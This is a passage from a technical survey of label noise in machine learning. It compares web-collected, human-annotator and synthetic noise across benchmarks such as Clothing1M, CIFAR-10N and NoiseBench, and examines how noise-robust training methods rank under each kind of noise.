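The calculation treats T as exact, although T was estimated from less than a tenth of the data. Random sampling error is not a serious problem, because even with only 14,000 corrected images the floor would be uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points. The class frequencies that Xiao and colleagues print beside their matrix give a floor of about 0.36, still far above 0.16.

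Bias would matter more. The matrix describes the images that Xiao and colleagues chose to correct, and the test assumes that the remaining million have the same errors. For class-dependent noise to remain possible, about 84% of labels in the full dataset would have to be the most common label for their class, against 62% in the corrected part. Mistakes by the people correcting the labels would also raise the floor. If those mistakes were unrelated to the sellers', they would have to affect about a quarter of the images to explain the gap, since 0.84 × 0.74 is about 0.62. Neither seems likely alone, though the two could combine.

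The independence of the two halves of the data is harder to defend. Xiao and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the validation and test images, but not near-duplicates within the million noisy ones. A seller may post several photographs of one coat with the same wrong keyword, and a random split would put some in each half. A network could then predict the held-out label by recognising the coat. Such errors would still depend on the image in a sense, but they would not show that difficult images are mislabelled more often. Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent test images, so the figure of 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰ should not be taken literally. Splitting the data by seller or product would show how much of the gap comes from repeated items.

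With these reservations, the test is good evidence that a single transition matrix does not describe the label noise in Clothing1M. Forward correction, which relies on such a matrix, improves on plain training there by less than a point in the results Chen and colleagues list (69.84% against 68.94%). They then generated image-dependent noise from a network's own predictions. Others have since tested the same hypothesis on human labels for CIFAR images.

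### Building web noise at a chosen rate

Clothing1M has one noise rate, which researchers can only estimate. They cannot vary it or compare the dataset with uniform flipping at the same rate. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark that allows both. They called label errors from the web "red noise" and uniform flipping "blue noise".

The controlled web noise benchmark starts from two clean datasets. Mini-ImageNet has 100 varied classes taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many image networks. Stanford Cars has 196 classes, each a particular make, model and year. The researchers searched Google Images by class name and by training image, then removed near-duplicates of the validation images. Three to five annotators judged whether each result's label was correct, and the majority decided. They made about 800,000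 annotations of 212,588 images and identified 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars.

To make a training set with web noise at rate p, Jiang and colleagues replaced p% of the clean images in each class with wrongly labelled web images and kept the labels unchanged. An image labelled "ladybug" might now show a fly. For uniform flipping, they kept the images and changed p% of the labels to other classes, so exactly p% of the labels are wrong. They made both versions at ten noise rates from 0% to 80%.

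The uniform and web versions of Mini-ImageNet are closely but not exactly matched. The uniform version has 60,000 training images and the web version has 50,000, because some classes had too few wrong web images. As a result, the accuracy of plain training differs by about two points even on the clean versions. More importantly, the matching controls only the noise rate. The two versions still differ in which images are wrong, how much those images resemble the class, and whether they belong to any class on the list.

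### How accuracy falls under each kind of noise

The table shows the results of plain training with Inception-ResNet-v2. Each cell lists the highest validation accuracy during training, then the accuracy at the end. "Fine-tuned" networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the others started from random weights.

| Dataset and starting point | Noise | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
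| Mini-ImageNet, random | uniform | 73.1 / 72.8 | 56.9 / 43.5 | 44.6 / 26.0 | 25.9 / 14.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, random | web | 70.9 / 68.5 | 64.5 / 54.7 | 57.6 / 49.0 | 48.8 / 39.8 |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | uniform | 85.1 / 83.3 | 81.6 / 61.0 | 80.5 / 40.9 | 76.1 / 19.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | web | 84.7 / 82.6 | 80.7 / 74.0 | 78.6 / 70.3 | 76.3 / 64.6 |
| Stanford Cars, random | uniform | 90.5 / 89.9 | 40.4 / 37.2 | 9.1 / 6.8 | 3.1 / 1.3 |
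| Stanford Cars, random | web | 90.8 / 90.8 | 77.4 / 76.9 | 66.2 / 66.2 | 43.3 / 43.0 |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | uniform | 91.2 / 90.6 | 69.3 / 56.8 | 47.5 / 32.8 | 16.1 / 10.8 |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | web | 91.0 / 90.7 | 82.2 / 81.4 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 60.0 / 57.7 |

In all four settings, web noise lowered final accuracy much less than uniform flipping did. The difference was most striking on Stanford Cars at 60% noise, the example Jiang and Yang (2020) give in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*. A network trained from random weights reached 66% accuracy with web noise and 9% with uniform flipping. Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images are related to the class, visually or in meaning. To check that the result did not come from mixing web images with the original ones, they also used training sets made only of web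 images, correct and incorrect. Final accuracy still varied much less across the ten noise rates than it did under uniform flipping.

This result does not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that image-dependent errors were more harmful than uniform ones at the same rate. The two experiments use different errors. Chen and colleagues gave real members of a class the label of a similar class, so the network learned from false information about its own classes. Most web errors add a picture from outside those classes, and training on a fly labelled "ladybug" does not teach the network that any ladybug is something else.

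The advantage of web noise also depends on when accuracy is measured. For fine-tuned networks on Mini-ImageNet, peak accuracy was slightly higher under uniform flipping at 40% and 60% noise, and nearly identical at 80% noise. With 80% noise, accuracy at the end of training was 19.7% under uniform flipping and 64.6% under web noise.

### Learning the general pattern first

Under uniform flipping, accuracy usually peaks early and then falls as the network memorises wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues took a large fall as a sign that the network had learned the general pattern first. On Mini-ImageNet with fine-tuning and 40% noise, the fall was 20.6 points under uniform flipping and 6.7 under web noise. On Stanford Cars, the fall under web noise was close to zero. They conclude that networks may not learn the general pattern first under web noise, at least when the classes are as similar as car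 models, and that stopping training early may then help little.

Their evidence for this is strongest with fine-tuning. When networks started from random weights on Stanford Cars, accuracy barely fell under uniform flipping either, going from 62.7% to 62.6% at 30% noise. The stability there therefore cannot be specific to web noise. It may have more to do with the dataset, which has only about 42 training images per class, or with the training schedule. A small fall can also mean either that the network never learned the general pattern, or that it learned the pattern and the wrong images did little to disrupt it. An accuracy of 66% among 196 kinds of car, with 60% of the training images wrong, fits the second reading better.

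Under both readings, methods that stop at the peak can recover little accuracy. The readings differ for sample selection, because a network that has learned the pattern may still give mislabeled images a higher loss than correctly labeled ones, in which case the small-loss rule can work.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights raised accuracy under both uniform and web noise, especially when the noise was heavy. On Stanford Cars with 60% noise, peak accuracy rose from 9.1% to 47.5% for uniform noise and from 66.2% to 73.2% for web noise. Jiang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as a simple first defence against label noise.

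They also compared seven network designs, whose accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6% to 83.6%. Designs that did better on ImageNet also generally did better after fine-tuning on noisy data. Under web noise the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. They found no such correlation when they trained the networks from random weights.

Mini-ImageNet's 100 classes come from ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet has already learned them from clean labels. Fine-tuning that network on a noisy version mostly tests whether it loses what it learned, and peak accuracy will come early and stay high. Stanford Cars is a fairer test of the advice because ImageNet does not sort cars by model and year.

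### Methods compared on both kinds of noise

Jiang and colleagues tuned several noisy-label methods separately at each of the ten noise rates, then averaged each method's best peak accuracies. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. S-Model adds a layer that learns a transition matrix, and Bootstrap mixes each label with the network's own prediction. Mixup, used here on its own, is the image blending that ELR+ also uses. MentorNet weights images by their loss, and the version used here ignores those with a high loss. MentorMix, the researchers' own method, uses MentorNet's weights to choose which images to blend.

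| Method | Mini-ImageNet, random start: uniform | web | Stanford Cars, fine-tuned: uniform | web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 58.3 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 82.4 |
| S-Model | 58.7 | 64.6 | 69.7 | 82.4 |
| Dropout | 59.3 | 65.7 | 71.7 | 83.8 |
| Bootstrap | 60.1 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 82.8 |
| Mixup | 60.7 | 66.0 | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| MentorNet | 61.8 | 65.1 | 75.9 | 82.6 |
| MentorMix | 70.9 | 67.0 | 78.2 | 86.9 |

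Among these seven methods, MentorNet ranked second under uniform flipping in both settings but fifth under web noise, where it did worse than plain dropout. It is the clearest example of the small-loss rule in the comparison, and it probably did worse on web noise because a mislabeled image that resembles its assigned class does not have an unusually high loss. MentorNet's rank hardly changed in the two settings missing from the table, so the reversal is not universal, and several of the gaps are less than a point. The margins of error that Jiang and colleagues report describe the spread across noise rates, not across repeated runs.

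The size of the improvement changed more consistently between noise types than the order of the methods. On Mini-ImageNet with networks trained from scratch, MentorMix gained 12.6 points over plain training under uniform flipping and 2.1 under web noise. Plain training lost less under web noise, but that explains only part of the difference. Compared with clean data, plain training lost an average of 14.8 points under uniform flipping, and MentorMix recovered about 85% of that loss. Under web noise, plain training lost 6.0 points, and MentorMix recovered about a third. Jiang and colleagues describe web noise as less harmful but harder for current methods to overcome.

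"Beyond Synthetic Noise: Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels" reports that MentorMix consistently beat the other methods. It had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, but on Stanford Cars with web noise and random initialization, dropout averaged 84.1% and MentorMix 83.6%.

### Errors outside the class list

The transition matrix can only describe noise in images whose true class is one of the dataset's classes. If a fly is labelled "ladybug" in a dataset with no fly class, its true class has no row in the matrix. Researchers call this open-set noise, as opposed to closed-set noise, in which the correct label is another class in the dataset. A method that corrects labels cannot repair an open-set error, because every label it could choose is wrong.

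Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, measured how common such errors are in WebVision, a dataset of 2.4 million images collected by searching Google and Flickr for the 1,000 ImageNet class names. *WebVision Challenge* (2017) had already reported many outliers after three users voted on each of 200,000 images. Albert and colleagues drew three random samples of 2,000 images from the first 50 classes and sorted them by hand. On average, 70.3% of the labels were correct, 24.4% of the images belonged to no class on the list, and 5.3% belonged to a different class on the list. Open-set errors were thus about four fifths of all errors.

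Clothing1M's images came from clothing sites, so nearly all of them show some kind of garment, and *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (2022) describes the dataset's noise as entirely closed-set. Two datasets that papers often list together as "real-world noise" therefore contain almost opposite kinds of error.

The ranking of methods can differ between web-noise datasets. Albert and colleagues designed an algorithm, DSOS, that replaces the label of a suspected closed-set error with the network's prediction. For a suspected open-set error, it trains the network towards giving every class the same probability. Trained on the WebVision subset and tested on ImageNet images, a pair of DSOS networks reached 75.88%, against 75.20% for DivideMix. On Clothing1M, DivideMix was ahead with 74.76% against 74.13%. Both gaps are under one percentage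 point, so the reversal is only suggestive. The benefit of DSOS was clearer on the benchmark of Jiang and colleagues. With 80% web noise on Mini-ImageNet, DSOS peaked at 55.3%, MentorMix at 50.2% and plain training at 48.8%.

Open-set errors can also make a noise-robust method perform worse than plain training. Albert and colleagues replaced 60% of CIFAR-100 images with pictures from ImageNet and gave random labels to a further 20%. Early-learning regularisation (ELR) reached a peak accuracy of 31.2%, compared with 46.0% for plain training. With 20% of each kind of error, both reached about 64%. ELR keeps the network close to its early predictions, which has no obvious benefit for a picture that belongs to no class, because no prediction for it can be right.

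Researchers disagree about whether open-set images are harmful in themselves. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (2023) calls the usual assumption of harm "questionable". When Albert and colleagues added their treatment of open-set images to a version of DSOS that handled only closed-set errors, peak accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20% of each kind of noise rose from 68.1% to 70.5%, so the images had some use. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) replaced 30% or 60% of CIFAR-10 images with randomly labeled CIFAR-100 images. Removing the foreign images and retraining lowered accuracy from 95.11% to 93.77% at 30% and to 90.98% at 60%.

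Those numbers are hard to accept as they stand. Plain training has the same accuracy at both rates, although the first dataset should contain 35,000 correctly labelled images and the second 20,000. In another of the paper's settings, with 30% of each kind of error, retraining on the 20,000 clean images gave 75.64%, far below the 90.98% from a clean set of the same size. The direction of the result is plausible, since random labels on unrelated pictures do not conflict with the correct labels, but the experiment needs repeating.

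### Web errors and annotator errors

Like annotator error, web noise depends on the image. Jiang and Yang note, for example, that people confuse the Honda Civic with the Honda Accord more often from the side than from the front. The benchmark is therefore a useful warning that a large gain under uniform flipping may be small under other types of noise.

Web noise is a weaker guide to annotators' mistakes, because a search engine starts from a class name and looks for pictures, while an annotator starts from a picture and picks a class. Many of the pictures a search finds belong to no class on the list. In a dataset like CIFAR-10, by contrast, each picture belongs to one of the ten classes, so all the mistakes are closed-set.

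The way the images were selected widens the difference. Three to five people checked each image, and the benchmark includes an image as mislabelled only if most of them saw that its label was wrong. They disagreed about only 11% of all the images, so these are errors that people readily notice. Annotators make the errors they fail to notice, and an image that fooled most of the checkers would have entered the collection as correctly labelled.

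Clothing1M is closer in this respect, since a person described each garment and the mistakes are between similar classes. However, software derived the labels from descriptions that sellers wrote to sell clothes, and no version of the dataset has the same average transition matrix with image-independent errors. Neither dataset can show how much of a change in ranking comes from the dependence on the image alone. That requires a fixed set of images with known classes, labels that people chose for them, and a matched control.

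## Human labels on CIFAR and how they change the ranking

In 2022, Jiaheng Wei and colleagues released CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add human labels to the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the images again. The images and their original labels stayed the same, so researchers can count the wrong human labels and create a matched control by adding synthetic label noise to the same images.

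### Five sets of labels for the same images

Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and one worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, report that 747 workers labelled an average of 201 images each for CIFAR-10N. Wei and colleagues turned the three labels per image into five label sets.

| Label set | Label used for each image | Noise rate |
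|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | majority vote of the three workers | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | one worker's label | about 18% each |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | a wrong label if any worker gave one | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N fine labels | the only worker's label, out of 100 classes | 40.20% |

Building the Worst set requires the clean labels, because Worst uses a wrong label whenever at least one of an image's three workers gave one. This makes it much noisier than any of the single-worker sets. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies of 82.8%, 81.9% and 82.4% for the three single-worker sets. Together these sets contain about 53 wrong labels per 100 images, spread over only 40 of those images. So at least two thirds of the images that Worst mislabels are ones that only one of the three workers got wrong.

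The workers' mistakes overlapped little. If their mistakes were independent, Worst would have a noise rate of about 44%, and if they always erred on the same images, the rate would be about 18%. The actual rate is 40%, much closer to the independent case. Liu, Wei and colleagues compared the wrong answers directly and also found that people only sometimes repeat each other's mistakes.

Worst also exaggerates the difference between easy and hard images. In the running example of instance-dependent noise, a worker calls a sharp cat a dog 2% of the time and a blurred cat a dog 38% of the time. With three such workers, at least one "dog" label appears on 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, of the sharp cats, and on 1 − 0.62³, or about 76%, of the blurred ones. Each worker labels most blurred cats correctly, but in the Worst set "dog" outnumbers "cat" three to one on those images. Worst can therefore contain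 a false pattern that appears in no single worker's labels. The effect is weaker when workers' errors on similar images name several different classes, but Worst is still best treated as a stress test made from human errors.

Some labels counted as noise are reasonable answers. Wei and colleagues found images that contain objects from two classes. For instance, a photograph of a man holding a flatfish would fit both "man" and "flatfish", which are separate classes in CIFAR-100. If the original label is "flatfish" and a worker chooses "man", the benchmark records an error.

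### Testing whether the errors depend on the image

Wei and colleagues tested whether the human noise could be class-dependent, meaning that errors depend only on an image's class. They divided the images of each class into five groups of similar images and computed a transition vector for each group, the share of its images that received each possible label. If the noise were class-dependent, the five groups within a class would have the same transition vector, apart from chance. To see how much variation chance produces, they did the same with synthetic class-dependent noise. They rejected the hypothesis that the human noise was class-dependent, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶.

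CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a group contains about 1,000 images on average. Chance alone would move the error rate of a group that size by only one or two percentage points, so even modest differences between groups are easy to detect. The tiny p-value therefore shows that the errors depend on the image, but not that the dependence is strong.

Unlike the test that Chen and colleagues applied to Clothing1M, this one also detects groups that differ only in error rate. An ideal learner could handle such noise without harm, so the rejection alone does not imply that human labels are more damaging than labels with class-dependent noise.

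The images that people mislabel are often not the ones that networks find hard. Liu, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10N with 13 different methods and grouped held-out images by the classifiers' confidence. When confidence rose by ten points, the classifiers' accuracy rose by about ten points but the workers' accuracy rose by only about one. People were more accurate than the classifiers on low-confidence images. Difficulty for people was a better guide to the accuracy of both groups. People and classifiers both did worse on images ranked as harder by annotators' speed and agreement in CIFAR-10H, a separate collection with at least 47 human labels per image.

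### The matched control

To measure how image dependence affects accuracy, Wei and colleagues generated synthetic class-dependent labels with the same average transition matrix as the human labels. This control has the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes, and differs only in which images are mislabeled. In the Worst version of the cat example, about 41% of all cats are labeled "dog" if half of them are blurred. The matched control spreads these errors evenly across sharp and blurred cats, so "cat" remains the most common label for both.

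On the Worst set, plain training was 9.00 points more accurate with the synthetic labels than with the human ones. The gap was 7.08 points for Forward correction, which uses a single transition matrix that is exactly right for the synthetic labels but wrong for the human ones. It was 2.63 points for Co-teaching+, a later version of Co-teaching in which the two networks concentrate on examples where their predictions disagree. It was 0.44 points for CAL, a loss correction that Zhu, Liu and Liu designed for instance-dependent noise, and 0.29 for DivideMix. ELR was 1.64 points more accurate with the human labels.

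Adding each gap to the accuracy on human labels gives the accuracy on the matched control.

| Method | Human labels (Worst) | Gap | Matched synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 77.69% | 9.00 | 86.69% |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.26% | 2.63 | 85.89% |
| CAL | 85.36% | 0.44 | 85.80% |

The order of these methods reverses between the synthetic and human labels. Plain training beats Co-teaching+ by 0.8 points and CAL by 0.9 on the synthetic labels, but loses to them by 5.6 and 7.7 points on the human labels. The synthetic differences are small enough that another random draw of the noise might change the order, but the shift between the two sets of labels is much harder to attribute to chance. A researcher who used only the synthetic labels would conclude that Co-teaching+ and CAL are no better than plain training, although both are clearly worth using on the human labels.

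The direction of this result is unexpected, because researchers usually worry that synthetic noise makes noisy-label methods look better than they are. On controlled web noise, the gains over plain training were smaller than under uniform flipping. The two results may differ partly because Jiang and colleagues compared web noise with uniform flipping at the same noise rate, whereas Wei and colleagues also matched the confusions between classes. A method's gain can therefore grow or shrink on realistic noise, depending on the synthetic noise used for comparison.

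The top of the ranking is more stable. DivideMix stays near the top with both human and synthetic labels, and its accuracy barely changes. Synthetic labels could be enough to identify the best method, but not to choose between simpler ones.

Human labels reduce accuracy more than class-dependent noise from the same matrix, even without the selection step that produces Worst. Lim and colleagues report a difference of up to 6% on Random 1, which contains one worker's label per image. They chose this set for their study because the difference was larger there than on Random 2 or Random 3.

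On CIFAR-100N, the gaps between synthetic and human labels were small. Each of its labels comes from a single worker, so its 40% noise does not exaggerate the errors on hard images as Worst does. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Random 1 also uses single-worker labels and still showed a reduction. Errors in CIFAR-100's test labels also make small gaps hard to interpret.

A second ranking on CIFAR-10N comes from 13 methods that Liu, Wei and colleagues trained on human labels. They trained on 40,000 images and measured accuracy on the other 10,000 against the original labels. Plain training reached 85.0%, and only one method did worse. CAL reached 88.7%, Co-teaching+ 89.1% and the original Co-teaching 90.0%. Plain training again trailed CAL and Co-teaching+, but the order of those two changed. All 13 classifiers were more accurate than the workers whose labels they learned from.

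The same problem seems to persist in recent comparisons. Animal-10N contains 55,000 photographs of easily confused animals, about 8% of them mislabeled by people. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports that several methods with strong results on synthetic noise do worse on this dataset, and suggests that their designers may have tuned them to artificial corruptions. This evidence is weaker than the CIFAR-10N comparison because there is no matched control, so the images or the network, a VGG-19, could also explain the lower scores.

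### How networks learn human errors

Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorise human errors faster than class-dependent errors with the same transition matrix. Methods that depend on a delay before memorisation, such as small-loss selection, therefore have less time to separate wrong labels from correct ones.

"Memorise" covers two different processes, which Lim and colleagues separated. They defined the memorisation of a training example as

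P(network predicts the example's label after training with it) − P(network predicts that label after training without it).

To estimate both probabilities, they took the wrong labels in Random 1 and an equal number of correct ones. They trained 1,500 networks, leaving out a random 30% of these examples each time, then repeated the procedure with synthetic class-dependent labels.

They expected wrong human labels to have low memorisation scores, because a network could learn systematic errors from other images. Instead, low scores were more common among the wrong synthetic labels. This is because a score can be low for two reasons. The network may be likely to predict the wrong label whether or not it trained on that example, because similar images carry the same error. Or it may be unlikely to predict the label in either case, because it never learns it. Wrong synthetic labels were often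 never learned and did little harm. Wrong human labels were more often predicted even without training on the example, which makes them hard for a training method to distinguish from correct labels.

Lim and colleagues then examined the wrong human labels for which both probabilities were above 0.6. They placed the images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, where similar pictures lie close together. The mislabelled images formed tight groups inside their true classes, and their wrong labels usually matched the nearest neighbouring class. One group of deer was often labelled "horse", and a group of airplanes "ship" or "bird". These are real examples of the recognisable groups that can teach a network a false rule. The deer may be a special case, since Lim and colleagues note that they resemble moose and may not belong to any of the dataset's classes.

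Other measurements also show that human errors are less isolated than random ones. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) estimates how much information each training example adds to the network's weights beyond what the rest of the data supplies. On the Aggregate set, mislabelled images added more than correctly labelled ones, but the increase was smaller than with random flips. People are more likely to mislabel a dog on grass as "deer" than as "airplane", and "deer" fits better with what the network learns from other images.

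In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim and colleagues turned the groups into a noise generator, which picks random regions within each class in the CLIP space and relabels every image there as the nearest other class. They compared it with noise that another generator places near a network's decision boundary, where the network is unsure between two classes. With 35% noise on CIFAR-10, all five existing methods lost between 5.4 and 9 points under the grouped noise but kept the same order. With 70% noise on CIFAR-100, the order changed:

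| Method | 70% noise near the boundary | 70% noise in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.1% | 17.5% |
| LRA-Diffusion | 57.2% | 11.8% |
| LRA-Diffusion with the researchers' soft labels | 62.4% | 15.1% |

LRA-Diffusion borrows labels from the most similar images, which helps only if those images are labelled correctly. If a whole group has the same wrong label, the borrowed labels repeat the error. The researchers' own variant averages labels over 100 neighbours to include images outside the group. They describe it as the best method in every setting, but plain training beat it at 70% grouped noise on both CIFAR datasets. Few methods could do well there, because at that rate the most common label is wrong in most regions of the image space.

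### The same pattern in text

Researchers have repeated the comparison on text, with less carefully matched controls. Wu, Ding and colleagues (*NoisywikiHow*, 2023) collected 89,143 short instructions from the how-to website wikiHow. A network has to sort them into 158 categories. For example, "Check calories on food packaging" belongs to "Losing Weight".

Wu and colleagues simulated human error instead of collecting labels from annotators, though they call the noise "real-world". To create a wrong example, they kept the label and replaced the instruction with the most similar one from another category. They started with the instructions that had the closest substitutes, assuming people would confuse those most easily. Some substitutes came from outside the 158 categories, so the dataset also has open-set errors, as web noise does. As a control, they used uniform flipping, which matches the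 simulated noise only in its rate.

Besides Co-teaching and mixup, they tested several other methods. Data Parameter learns weights for classes and examples, SR changes the training objective to favour confident predictions, and CNLCU selects low-loss examples while accounting for uncertainty in the loss. SEAL, from the same paper by Chen and colleagues as the Clothing1M test, repeatedly retrains the network, using its averaged predictions as labels for the next round. The table gives peak test accuracies.

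| Method | Uniform, 40% | Similar text, 40% | Uniform, 60% | Similar text, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 55.66 | 54.57 | 51.49 | 49.75 |
| Mixup | 57.01 | 55.91 | 51.80 | 51.59 |
| Data Parameter | 55.81 | 54.70 | 51.69 | 50.94 |
| SR | 56.80 | 55.22 | 51.90 | 50.14 |
| Co-teaching | 56.92 | 54.57 | 52.95 | 49.20 |
| CNLCU | 57.16 | 54.95 | 52.51 | 50.91 |
| SEAL | 58.97 | 57.35 | 54.66 | 52.73 |

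At 60% noise, Co-teaching ranked second of the seven methods under uniform flipping but last under the similar-text noise, where it did worse than plain training. Wu and colleagues explain this by comparing losses after four epochs at 40% noise. The losses of correctly and incorrectly labeled examples were clearly separate under uniform flipping but overlapped under the similar-text noise, so the small-loss rule could not distinguish them. Many of the differences between methods are only about a point, and the table does not show the spread across repeated runs. SEAL was first in all four columns, so here too only the order below first place changed.

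Wu and colleagues conclude that networks generalise better under the similar-text noise than under uniform flipping, because test accuracy stayed much flatter over 20 epochs. But the table shows that plain training reaches a lower peak accuracy under the similar-text noise at both 40% and 60%. Chen and colleagues saw the same lower peak and smaller fall on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Whether the noise counts as easier or harder than uniform flipping depends on whether accuracy is measured at its peak or at the end of training.

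*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) contains 502,310 product titles from the Polish marketplace Allegro in 5,692 categories. Sellers had put 15% of the products in the wrong category, and customer complaints and clean-ups by staff revealed these errors. Plain training reached 71.97% accuracy under uniform flipping at the same rate and 63.71% on the sellers' errors. ELR improved on plain training by an average of 1.3 points under three kinds of class-dependent noise but by 0.01 points on the sellers' errors. Self-paced learning, which discards the examples with the highest losses, was 0.6 points better than plain training under uniform flipping and 4.6 points worse on the sellers' errors.

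Rączkowska and colleagues also counted how often networks repeated a wrong label on products they had not trained on. The rate was close to zero under uniform flipping and reached 70% on the sellers' errors, so the network had learned the sellers' habits and applied them to new products. None of the controls used the real transition matrix, and in some categories more than half of the products had the wrong label, such as safety shoes listed as ankle boots. Class-dependent noise with the same matrix would also put the wrong label in the majority in such a category, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the individual product from that of its category.

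*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) did use such a control, for the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. It has six noisy versions of the same sentences, with errors from experts, crowd workers, automatic rules and a large language model, among others. Each version was compared with simulated labels, generated from how often its classes were confused with one another. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of true names a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct. On average, real errors lowered F1 by 2.5 points more than simulated ones. The exception was a version labelled by many simple rules, where simulated errors lowered F1 by 2.8 points more than real ones. The simulated sets had slightly more errors when counted by whole names, so the average difference may be an underestimate.

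Training also differed between simulated and real errors. With simulated errors, the network's predictions at first matched the clean labels more often than the noisy ones, and it memorised the errors much later. With real errors, its predictions matched the noisy labels more often from the start. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore tested how much perfectly timed early stopping could help by choosing the epoch with the best score on the clean test set. This raised F1, averaged over the six noisy versions and a clean one, only from 77.2 to 77.8, while training on just the sentences without errors raised it to 86.0. The best of six noise-robust methods reached 78.4, and the other five did no better than plain training. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) gives one reason why correct examples are hard to find in practice. On a dataset of tweets, uniform and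 class-dependent errors had high, distinctive losses, while the losses of human errors overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled examples.

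## Generating noise by random projection of the image

Noisy human labels exist for only a few datasets and noise rates, but a noise generator can corrupt any cleanly labelled dataset at any rate. In 2020 Xia and colleagues published a generator alongside their part-dependent method, and it became a common source of "instance-dependent" noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The generator multiplies each image by random weights, and the result determines which wrong label the image is likely to get.

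### The procedure

The generator starts from images with clean labels, a list of K classes and a nominal noise rate τ.

1. For each image, draw a flip rate q from a normal distribution with mean τ and standard deviation 0.1, truncated to the range from 0 to 1.
2. For each class, fill a matrix with random weights from a standard normal distribution. The matrix has one row per input value and one column per class. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, so each matrix for CIFAR-10 is 3,072 × 10.
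3. Multiply the image by the matrix of its clean class, which gives one score per class.
4. Mask the clean class by setting its score to minus infinity.
5. Apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The wrong classes now have shares that add up to 1, and the clean class has a share of 0.
6. Multiply the shares by q, and give the clean class the probability 1 − q.
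7. Draw the training label from these probabilities.

In an invented example, a photograph of a cat has only three pixels, with values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. There are four classes, and the flip rate drawn for this image is 23%.

| Class | Random weights for the three pixels | Score | Share of the errors | Probability of this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.3, 1.2, −0.5 | 0.26, then masked | 0% | 77.0% |
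| dog | 0.5, −1.0, 0.3 | 0.40 | 27.5% | 6.3% |
| frog | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.20 | 61.3% | 14.1% |
| ship | −0.6, 0.7, −0.2 | −0.50 | 11.2% | 2.6% |

The score for "frog" is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. This cat is more than twice as likely to be mislabeled "frog" as "dog", but only because of the weights the generator drew. Another random draw could make "ship" the most likely error for the same photograph.

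### What depends on the image

The generator draws q independently of the image, so a sharp cat and a blurred cat have the same expected chance of a wrong label. It therefore cannot produce the running example of instance-dependent noise, in which 2% of sharp cats and 38% of blurred ones are mislabeled. At a nominal noise rate of 20%, about 20% of each would be mislabeled. Only the wrong class that the label moves to depends on the pixels.

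In their appendix, Xia and colleagues argue that letting the flip rate vary between images is more realistic and makes the noise harder to model. In fact the variation leaves no trace in the noisy dataset. The generator uses each q once, to draw a single label, and q is unrelated to the image. For any wrong class j, the probability of the label is therefore

P(ỹ = j | x, y) = q̄ × πⱼ(x),

where q̄ is the average flip rate and πⱼ(x) is the share from step 5. Suppose a coin toss gives each image a flip rate of either 10% or 30%. The resulting labels follow exactly the same distribution as labels from a generator that uses 20% for every image, so no algorithm could tell the two datasets apart.

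Several difficulties of instance-dependent noise disappear as a result. The correctly labelled images are a random sample of their class, so a method that selects them perfectly loses no part of the class, unlike in the case Chen and colleagues describe. Wrong labels are as common on easy images as on hard ones, which suits the small-loss rule. If q̄ is below one half, the correct label is the most common one in every recognisable group of images. The test Chen and colleagues applied to Clothing1M could not distinguish this noise from class-dependent noise.

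The label an image is flipped to follows a pattern, but not one an annotator would recognise. Neighbouring pixels get unrelated weights, so the scores do not reflect shape, blur or resemblance between classes. Nearly identical images still get nearly identical scores, so a network could in principle learn which cat images tend to be relabelled as frogs.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* measures how much the noise varies within a class by taking the squared distance between each image's row of label probabilities and the average row of its class, then averaging over all images. The result is zero for class-dependent noise. For the random-projection generator, it can be at most about 0.055 at a nominal noise rate of 20%, against roughly 0.12 for the two other generators that the paper compares at similar rates. At a nominal 50%, it could reach 0.24,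 above most of the values in that comparison. The measure includes every difference between images, even the blind variation in q. At a nominal 50%, that variation alone contributes 0.02, even if every cat had the same destination and the noisy labels were indistinguishable from class-dependent ones.

### A nominal 10% is nearly 13%

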